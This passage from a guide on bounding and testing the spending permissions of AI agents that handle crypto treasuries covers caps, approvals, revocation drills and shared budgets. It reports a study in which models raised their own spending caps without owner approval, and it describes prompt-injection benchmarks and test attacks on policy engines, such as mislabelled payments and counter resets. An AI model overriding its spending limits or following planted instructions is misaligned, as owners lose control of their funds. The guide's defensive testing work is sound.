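The balance can still grow beyond what the owner intended, either through profits or through deposits from strangers, as happened with Lobstar Wilde. *Agent Configuration*, the documentation for an agent payment service, describes a setting that automatically returns unused funds to the main account.

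The same service can refill the agent's wallet from the main account, up to a daily limit. This is convenient but weakens the protection, because the most the agent can lose is now the starting balance plus the loss bound for transfers, with the refill limit as the cap. With $1,000 in the wallet and refills of up to $1,000 in any 24 hours, an agent that misbehaves can lose $4,000 in 60 hours and $32,000 in 30 days. The refill limit is now a spending cap on the main account and must be enforced as reliably as any other cap. Without a refill limit, the agent can gradually drain the main account. Automatic refills also remove a warning sign, since the wallet never stays empty for long.

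Leverage, which means trading with borrowed money or with futures that require only a small deposit, also undermines the limit. If the owner deposits $10,000 and the agent takes a $100,000 position, the leverage is 10, and a 10% fall in the price erases the deposit. Leverage multiplies trading costs as a share of the deposit too, so losing 0.5% of that position to slippage and fees takes 5% of the deposit.

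The loss can also exceed the deposit. An exchange normally closes a losing position before the collateral runs out, but it may not do so in time if the price falls suddenly. Whether the customer then owes the difference depends on the exchange's terms and the type of account. Binance lets an owner withhold permission for margin and futures trading, which keeps the maximum loss to the deposit. Bybit, another exchange, offers a less drastic option: owners of its sub-accounts for AI agents can limit leverage as well as assets and transfers.

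An agent with a small balance may miss trades, and somebody has to refill the account. Owners who get tired of this may deposit far more than the agent needs, which is another form of excessive permission.

### Who may change a limit

A spending cap limits an agent only if the agent cannot change it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the leading models tested sometimes raised their own spending caps without the owner's approval.

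A request for a higher limit must therefore reach the owner through a channel that the agent cannot use. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm each change, which protects the limit only if the agent cannot read the owner's email. Circle warns, "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account," because anyone who can read the inbox can use the code to log in and change the spending policies. It advises owners to enter the code themselves.

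Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions for agents, also requires a human to supply the code. But this is only an instruction to a model, and Circle acknowledges in its terms that it cannot verify whether the user authorised a request made with valid credentials. Coinbase's *Authenticate Wallet* describes logging in to the command-line wallet with an emailed code, so owners of that wallet should keep the agent out of their email too.

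Personal assistants often need email, which makes the warning hard to follow. One solution is to register the wallet under an address the agent never uses. Approving changes on a separate phone or hardware key is better still, provided the agent cannot read the device's messages or operate it remotely. An owner-only settings page needs the same protection, because an agent with access to the owner's logged-in browser might be able to open it.

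Lowering a limit or disconnecting an agent should be quick, but raising a limit is more dangerous and can wait for a second person's approval or a one-day delay. The provider should also replace an old rule with a new one in a single step. To edit a list of permitted addresses in Circle's wallet, an owner has to reset the rules for that blockchain and then set them again. It would be prudent to end the agent's session before the reset, so that it cannot act while the list is missing.

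*Spend limits*, by the wallet provider Cobo, describes a stricter arrangement in which Cobo fixes the limits when the agent's mandate takes effect and nobody can alter them afterwards. This works well for a task with a known budget. The owner must still control approval of new mandates, or the agent could obtain another one with higher limits.

### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval requests when there are too many, so requiring a person to approve every payment may not be safer than a spending cap. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts. They argue that people are likely to accept broad increases in an agent's authority to get on with their work.

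The 93% approval rate alone does not prove that those users were careless. If 7% of the prompts were harmful, a perfect reviewer would have approved 93% of all prompts. Someone who refused 7% at random would have had the same approval rate but let through 93% of the harmful ones. Measuring how well people review requires the share of harmful requests they approve, which cannot be calculated from the overall approval rate. People may also take more care over payments than over a coding agent's commands, many of which they can undo.

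The workload makes it hard to have a person approve every payment. If an agent makes 200 payments a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, checking them all takes over an hour a day. Few people would do this carefully for long. If only five payments exceed the approval threshold, the same person needs less than two minutes and can look at each one properly.

A threshold also needs a cap on the total that the agent can spend without approval, because otherwise the agent could make many payments just below the threshold. The owner then reviews only the payments that exceed one of these limits. The owner can also review related requests together, as Parkinson and colleagues propose for an agent that has used up its privilege budget. Another language model could do some of the reviewing, but they note that an attacker may be able to subvert that model too.

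As with Lobstar Wilde's gifts, the approval request should come from the transaction itself, so the provider's server should generate it. It should also show details that would expose a likely mistake.

| What the request shows | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact amount in tokens and dollars, and its share of the balance | A misplaced decimal point or a misread balance |
| The full recipient address and any earlier payments to it | A payment to an attacker's address |
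| For a swap, the minimum return and an independent price | A poor price |
| For a leveraged trade, the total position and the price at which the exchange would close it | More risk than the deposit suggests |
| For a token approval, the spender and the approved amount | Continuing access for another contract |
| For a new limit, the old and new caps, and how often the agent has asked | A gradual increase in authority |

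The agent's reason for the payment can also help, but the request should show it separately and label it as unverified. If the owner does not answer, the request should expire without payment.

Binance's confirmation step falls short of this. According to Binance, the agent restates an order's asset, direction, type and amount in the chat, then waits for the user to say yes. The agent both writes the request and interprets the answer. If the server does not check for a confirmation itself, an agent that skips the question can still place the order. It is also unclear whether users must confirm every trade. Binance promises this in its documentation, but Cadena 3 reports that a company representative told TechCrunch that users can let an agent trade without approving each order.

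### Server limits or on-chain limits

A server can apply rules that are difficult to write into a smart contract. It can add up spending across several blockchains, use a private fraud model and respond to a new threat within minutes. The owner can also change a limit without paying a network fee or, for a DAO, holding a vote.

Hosted wallets can also screen transactions. Circle checks transfers against sanctions lists before submitting them to the blockchain, and Coinbase's command-line wallet blocks transactions rated as high-risk. Screening is useful alongside a list of permitted recipients, but it is a poor substitute for one because a thief can create a new address with no history, which may pass the checks.

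Recovery depends on who holds the money. An exchange holds the assets itself, so it can freeze an account, restore a lost login or stop a withdrawal that has not yet left. A hosted wallet gives the owner less help. Circle splits the signing key into two shares, and every signature requires both, so Circle cannot move the money alone. This protects the owner against theft by Circle but also prevents Circle from retrieving a payment or replacing a lost key share.

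The main drawback of server-side limits is dependence on the provider. Circle may suspend its service at any time without notice. If it did so while an agent was managing a loan, it might be impossible to add collateral through the wallet before the lending contract sold the existing collateral. An on-chain policy keeps working as long as the blockchain does, and the owner key can still move the funds if the agent's software fails.

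On-chain rules are also easier to verify. Members of the ENS DAO can read the exact conditions that bind their treasury manager, whereas Circle's customers can see the settings but not the code that applies them. A hosted provider can fix a mistake for all its customers at once, which did not happen with the fault in the Zodiac modules, but an attacker who breaks into the provider's system may also reach all of them.

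Anyone who holds a wallet's full private key can bypass spending limits enforced on a provider's server, as with any off-chain policy layer. Circle lets owners connect an existing wallet to its command-line tool, but it does not control that wallet's key. A treasury that connected its main wallet this way could not rely on Circle's limits.

An owner can combine on-chain limits with the provider's limits by keeping the treasury in an on-chain account and giving the agent a small hosted wallet. Suppose the hosted wallet starts with $1,000, and the on-chain account can send it up to $1,000 in any seven days. The provider's server adds a cap of $200 a day, a list of allowed recipients and screening. If all the provider's controls failed, the agent could lose at most $2,000 in the first week, because the on-chain limit would still apply.

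## How to test a permission design before funding the agent

A calculated loss bound is correct only if the limits behind it work as the owner intended. An owner can check those limits before funding the agent by assuming that the model will do anything its credentials allow. Parkinson and colleagues make this assumption in their design for elastic least privilege, treating the model, everything it reads, its sub-agents and its tool servers as possible adversaries. They trust only the component that issues credentials, the checks on each resource, the stored rules and the log.

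The tester replaces the model with a script that submits whatever calls the tester chooses. The script can reach every limit in minutes and repeat the test exactly. A well-behaved model may never come near a limit, so months without trouble don't show that the limit works.

The tester first lists every route from the agent to the money. *AESP* (Jian Sheng Wang, 2026) describes a wallet protocol whose guarantees hold only if every signing request passes through its policy engine. The engine must read the amount and recipient from the transaction itself, and the agent must not be able to change the stored policies, spending counters or freeze status. A test script should try to break each of these conditions. It can call the signer directly, label a $100,000 payment as $100, reset the spending counter, or request a signature on a hash, a short fingerprint that hides the transaction's contents.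 If any attempt succeeds, the owner should assume the agent can spend the whole balance until someone fixes the fault.

### Four measures

A design that refuses every transaction has a loss bound of zero, so the loss bound alone is not enough to judge a design. The tester should read the settings from the live contract or server and calculate the bound from those, because they may differ from what the owner meant to enter.

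A second measure is the share of granted permissions that the agent uses. If a role allows 40 combinations of contract, function and token, and the agent used 6 of them in 90 days, it used 15%. The same measure applies to amounts, so an agent whose busiest day reached $60,000 used 30% of a $200,000 cap. A low share suggests that the owner could remove some permissions, although some may exist for emergencies. Parkinson and colleagues propose regular reviews in which the owner decides whether to remove unused permissions and make frequently requested ones permanent. They warn that frequent use is evidence that the agent needs a permission but does not make it safe to hold permanently.

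The share of legitimate tasks refused measures how much the limits interfere with the agent's work. *AESP* counts a legitimate request as a false positive if the policy engine either blocks it or sends it to a person, since both interrupt the task. The owner should also estimate the cost of each refusal, since refusing one loan repayment may cost thousands of dollars and refusing five routine swaps only a few.

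The last measure is the time from the first improper transaction until revocation takes effect. It has to be measured in drills, because the written procedure leaves out real delays. Parkinson and colleagues point out that revocation takes time to spread, that software may keep a copy of the old credential, and that requests already under way may still complete.

### Three designs for a $10 million treasury

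Suppose an organisation has a $10 million treasury and needs six hours to detect a problem and revoke the agent's access. It is considering three designs.

- Design A gives the agent the owner key.
- Design B gives the agent a sub-account holding $500,000, which can trade freely but can withdraw only to listed addresses.
- Design C leaves the money in the treasury and lets the agent only swap tokens, up to $200,000 in any rolling 24 hours, with slippage and fees of at most 1%. The proceeds always return to the treasury.

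Design A can lose the full $10 million within minutes, so the six-hour response makes no difference to the bound.

Design B can lose at most the $500,000 in its sub-account, provided the sub-account cannot borrow or refill itself. The withdrawal list prevents direct theft if the organisation controls every listed address, but it does not lower this limit, because rigged trades could still drain the balance.

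Under Design C, six hours is shorter than the 24-hour window, so the agent can sell at most $200,000 of tokens. With a 1% slippage limit, its execution loss is at most $2,000. But the slippage limit only compares the price paid with the market price at that moment. If the agent may buy any token, it can spend the $200,000 at market price on one that becomes worthless an hour later. The treasury then loses the full $200,000 even though the agent obeyed every rule. Design C therefore also needs an asset allowlist.

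An allowlist of ether and two major dollar stablecoins would make a total loss much less likely but would not remove market risk. If the agent put $200,000 into ether and the price fell by 20% before revocation, the treasury would lose about $40,000 on top of any execution loss. Capping the agent's ether holdings would reduce the potential loss.

The ranking of the designs also depends on the response time.

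| Time to revocation | Design A | Design B | Design C, if it may buy a token that becomes worthless | Design C, execution loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $10 million | $500,000 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| 30 hours | $10 million | $500,000 | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| 48 hours | $10 million | $500,000 | $600,000 | $6,000 |
| 30 days | $10 million | $500,000 | $6.2 million | $62,000 |

From 48 hours onwards, Design C without an asset allowlist can lose more than Design B, because Design B's account runs out of money while Design C can keep drawing on the whole treasury. Applying Design C's rules to Design B's sub-account would combine the advantages of both.

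### Replaying past transactions

The easiest test is to run the treasury's past transactions through the policy layer without signing them. Suppose Design C refuses 20 of last year's 400 transactions, or 5%. Of these, 12 are swaps above the cap and 8 are payments to suppliers. The large swaps may justify a higher cap or a rule for the owner's approval. Paying suppliers may not be the agent's job, in which case the tester should remove those payments from the set.

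The test set should include honest purchases that exceed their quotes and payments that fail. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) generates artificial payments using parameters measured in real systems. Among its honest purchases, 14.6% cost over 15% more than quoted, so a rule with that limit would block them. In addition, 20.3% of payments fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries pay twice because they don't reuse the original payment's identifier. Together, these rates mean that about 9% of payments go out twice without any attacker. A test set without failed payments would make a check for duplicates look unnecessary.

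Replay only covers tasks that the previous manager chose and market conditions that occurred. If the year had no crash, the test doesn't show how the permissions would work in one. The history may also contain an undetected theft, which the tester would count as a legitimate transaction, so somebody has to review the transactions before the test.

### Simulation on a copy of the blockchain

A tester can make a private copy of the blockchain's current state, then send transactions, change prices and move the clock forward without spending real money. The table lists some tests for Design C with an asset allowlist. The policy layer should refuse every attempt, except that it may accept one of the two simultaneous swaps and the first of the two late-night swaps.

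| Attempt | Fault that acceptance would reveal |
|---|---|
| Swap $200,001 | A missing cap, or an error in the token's decimals |
| Swap $150,000 at 23:00 and $60,000 at 01:00 | A counter that resets at midnight |
| Send two $150,000 swaps at the same moment | A race condition |
| Push down the price in one pool, then swap there | A price floor taken from that pool |
| Swap after switching off the price feed | Reliance on an old or missing price |
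| Swap into a listed token but send it to another address | A missing recipient condition |
| Let an unlisted contract spend the treasury's tokens | Approvals that escape the cap |

A simulation can miss what happens after the transaction. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) describes a basic check that simulates the expected party executing the intended transaction at the earliest permitted time. This shows little about what another party could do with the same signature later. The paper's stricter version also rejects any token approval left afterwards, any signed object that creates one, and any authorisation that lets a contract's code run in the owner's account. The tester should inspect the remaining permissions after each simulation and try submitting the signed object later from another address.

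The copy also has no rival traders unless the tester adds them, so it may show a better price than the real market would give. It contains today's contracts, which their developers may later replace.

### Adversarial testing

In an adversarial test, people who did not design the policy receive the agent's credentials, tools and a copy of the rules, then try to lose as much money as possible on the copied blockchain. The owner can compare the amount lost with the calculated loss bound. If the loss exceeds the bound, either the calculation or the enforcement is wrong.

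Wang has published a plan for a similar test but no results yet. The plan calls for 1,000 attack requests and 500 legitimate ones. About 950 of the attacks break at least one of eight rules, such as a spending cap or an address list. The other 50 or so each comply with every rule but cause harm together, for example by using up the daily allowance in minutes. The targets are to block at least 90% of attacks automatically and to block or escalate at most 5% of legitimate requests.

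A 90% target is too lenient for exact rules. The policy engine could miss all 50 combined attacks and another 50 that break a written rule, and still pass. If a rule forbids payments above $100, a single accepted payment of $101 shows a fault. The plan is stricter about human review. It counts requests sent to a person as workload, not as blocked attacks, because that person might approve every request.

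The plan also calls for removing one rule at a time to see how many more attacks get through. This shows which rules stop the most attacks that the others miss, but it can make two useful rules look redundant if both stop the same attacks. Removing both at once would show how many attacks get through without either.

Adversarial testing is limited by the testers' skill and time, and slow attacks are especially easy to miss. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, finds that existing benchmarks do not yet combine irreversible transactions, payments between agents and manipulation that builds up gradually. For example, an attacker might shift a price feed slightly every day so that no single trade looks wrong. A tester can simulate this attack over several weeks of trading on the copied blockchain.

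### Formal checking of rules

Formal checking uses logic to cover every case that a mathematical description of the rules allows, while ordinary tests cover only particular transactions. One method, model checking, explores every sequence of requests up to a chosen length. For example, it could find that two swaps, one just before midnight and one just after, get past a daily cap that resets at midnight. Parkinson and colleagues propose model checking for their own system but have not yet done it.

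*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which checks each action just before it happens. The owner writes the policy in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that always gives a definite answer from a finite set of facts. FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. A treasury could use this record to refuse any payment to a new address if a stranger's text may have influenced the payment. When one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE denies the action. When no rule applies, FORGE uses a default, which for a treasury should be refusal.

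FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies will never run, provided that every route by which the agent can act passes through FORGE and the facts it receives are accurate. The owner may still have written the wrong policy. Before deployment, software can look for contradictory or redundant rules and work out when a sensitive action would be allowed, although these checks are not always complete. A language model can translate a policy from English into Datalog, but the translation may be wrong, so someone must check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes reliable translation as an open research problem.

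A formal check of Design C could prove that no sequence of swaps breaks the turnover and slippage limits, but it would not reveal that the design has no asset allowlist.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks with AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which tool results can contain malicious instructions. All three agents in the table use GPT-4o and receive a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

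| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Reminder and rules about the source of each action's details | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| Reminder and a ban on consequential actions after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The total ban stopped slightly more attacks than the more selective rules, but agents under it completed only about half as many tasks. Most treasury agents have to read untrusted text, such as news or token descriptions, so a total ban could prevent nearly all trading.

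Rules don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%, with the gains mostly in tasks where it had blocked at least one action. When FORGE blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct the request and try again.

FORGE is less convenient for a treasury's most important limit, the rolling cap. Its rules have no built-in support for time, so the cap needs extra bookkeeping with timestamps. An owner could enforce the cap with a smart account and use FORGE for rules about where an instruction came from.

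### Regression tests and revocation drills

The owner should keep every attack that once worked, every boundary test and a sample of legitimate tasks, then run them all after each change to the model, prompt, tools, policy, contracts or the agent's own code. Bankr's rewrite of its agent, for example, dropped a working safeguard. A test of fixed rules should give the same result every time, so one failure is enough to halt the update. Tests that go through the model need several runs because its answers vary.

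Regression tests cover only known failures, and they can go out of date without anyone noticing. If an exchange renames a function, an old attack that calls it by its previous name will fail even if the limit is gone. The tester should occasionally switch off the limit on the copied blockchain and confirm that the attack still works.

In a revocation drill, a tester sends a small transaction that the rules permit but the agent's task does not require, such as a $10 swap. The staff on duty should not know about it in advance. The drill ends when every credential has stopped working. Recording how long staff take to notice, decide and revoke shows where to improve. The tester then checks whether the old session, open orders, token approvals and requests in progress still work. AESP's freeze command should reject waiting approval requests, block new actions and stay in force after a restart,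 and a drill can check all three.

The loss bound should use the slowest drill's response time, not the average, and even that may be too optimistic. If a real incident resembles the drills, then after five drills there is a one in six chance that it takes longer than all of them. After 19 drills, the chance is one in 20. A real attack may also be harder to handle, because the attacker can strike on a holiday or disable the device the owner uses to revoke access. Design C has some margin, since any response under 24 hours gives the same $200,000 turnover.

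### Adding up caps across agents

Five agents that each have their own Design C permissions can together sell $1 million of tokens a day. The execution loss can reach $10,000, and a worthless token can cost $1 million. A shared news feed can lead all five to make the same trade, even if they don't coordinate.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a simulation of 50 purchasing agents, each able to spend up to $50,000 per order, in an organisation that could tolerate a total loss exposure of $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy, every order passed its own checks, but the fleet exceeded the daily limit in all 300 runs, and its exposure averaged 2.4 times that limit. Under the same daily limit, ten agents stayed within it, while 1,000 agents exceeded it by a factor of 48.

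The remedy is a shared budget. Before each order, software outside the agents estimates how much of the order's value the organisation could not recover if it went wrong. The software reserves that amount in the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the organisation in a single step, and refuses the order if any of the three would exceed its limit. Reserving the money before the order is complete prevents two simultaneous requests from using the same allowance. In the simulation, the software reserved 52% of each order's value, a cautious estimate because the average loss was 25%. The fleet stayed within the limit in all 300 runs at the original size, and its average exposure was about half the limit.

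A circuit breaker, which stops all agents once observed losses reach the limit, worked less well. When losses were observed late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit, because the breaker reacts only after orders have gone through.

The shared budget depends on correct charges. When the simulation charged half the proper amount, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When the price alert also made orders harder to recover, the fleet exceeded its limit in 59% of runs. The second failure should seriously concern a treasury, because assets often become hardest to sell when many traders want to sell them. A treasury should charge payments to strangers at full value, since it may recover nothing. A $200,000 swap into ether could count as $42,000, allowing for 1% in slippage and fees and a 20% price fall.

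Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also used the published records of two benchmarks to examine how agents respond to shared influences. On average, a single planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents were working on different tasks. This supports the assumption that agents can fail together, but the budget has only been simulated, not deployed.

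One agent can also use up the shared budget and block the others, either by mistake or because an attacker controls it. In the simulation, giving a rogue workflow its own smaller budget let 89% of a neighbouring workflow's requests go through, up from 48%.

### When a tight limit causes the loss

Limits also cost money when they block useful transactions. *APEX* (2026), a test of a payment system for agents that buy online services, found that a budget policy reduced total spending from $550 to $400. But in the test of normal use, only half of the requests succeeded, because the budget ran out after ten requests. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared budget admitted all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the sudden burst that followed, much of which may have been sensible buying.

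A refusal can be most expensive during a crash. Suppose the treasury has borrowed $2.8 million in stablecoins against ether worth $4 million, and the lending contract starts selling the ether once the debt exceeds 80% of the ether's value. If the ether falls to $3.2 million, the debt must be no more than $2.56 million, so the agent has to repay at least $240,000. Design C permits only swaps, so the agent could repay nothing. Even if the owner allowed repayments under the same $200,000 cap, the agent would fall $40,000 short, leaving the debt at $2.6 million, or about 81% of the collateral. If the lending contract then cleared half of that debt at a 5% penalty, the treasury would lose $65,000.

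Design C's turnover cap can also trap the treasury in a failing token, since selling $2 million of it would take nine days even at a constant price.

Raising the general cap would solve these problems but would also let an attacker take more on an ordinary day. Waiting for the owner to raise it during a crash may take too long, especially at night. AESP's approval requests, for example, expire after 30 minutes by default.

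### Testing an emergency permission

A narrow emergency permission can allow the one action that a crash requires. For this loan, the agent could repay up to $600,000 in any seven days, but only when the debt exceeds 75% of the collateral's value at an independent price. The rule must also fix the borrower's address, because many lending contracts let anyone repay anyone else's loan. Otherwise, an attacker could use the treasury's money to pay off the attacker's own debt.

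Misuse of this permission would cost the treasury little. An unnecessary $600,000 repayment uses cash that the organisation may need for bills, but it reduces the debt by the same amount. The risk is greater if the agent must first swap another asset to get the right stablecoin. Allowing 3% slippage on emergency swaps could add as much as $18,000 to Design C's usual $2,000 execution loss, bringing the total to $20,000.

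The tester can create a crash on the copied blockchain and compare each result with the rule.

| Simulated situation | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The debt is 70% of the collateral's value | Refuse the repayment |
| The debt reaches 76% | Allow the repayment |
| The debt is at 76%, but the repayment names another borrower | Refuse it |
| Another repayment would take the seven-day total above $600,000 | Refuse it |
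| One exchange shows a crash, but the independent price does not | Refuse it |
| The independent price feed stops during the crash | Follow the rule the owner chose in advance |
| The debt returns to 70% | Refuse further repayments |

A policy layer should normally refuse a transaction when it has no reliable price. This repayment may deserve an exception, because wrongly allowing it costs little, while wrongly refusing it could trigger a forced sale. The owner might reasonably let the agent repay a smaller amount, such as $250,000, while the price feed is down.

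The tester should also raise network fees to the levels of a past crash and check that the agent holds enough ether to pay them. Otherwise a repayment could pass every rule and still not go through in time.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation supports keeping emergency spending separate from the ordinary budget. After a burst of orders used up the budget, they gave a separate authority a limited number of exceptions. This raised the success rate of later requests to 93% and added $75,000 of recorded exposure. An owner who does this has to add the emergency permission's possible loss to the ordinary loss bound.

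The owner should repeat the test whenever the loan changes. A $600,000 allowance protects a $2.8 million debt against a fall of about 31% in the price of ether. If both the debt and the collateral double, the same allowance covers a fall of only about 22%.
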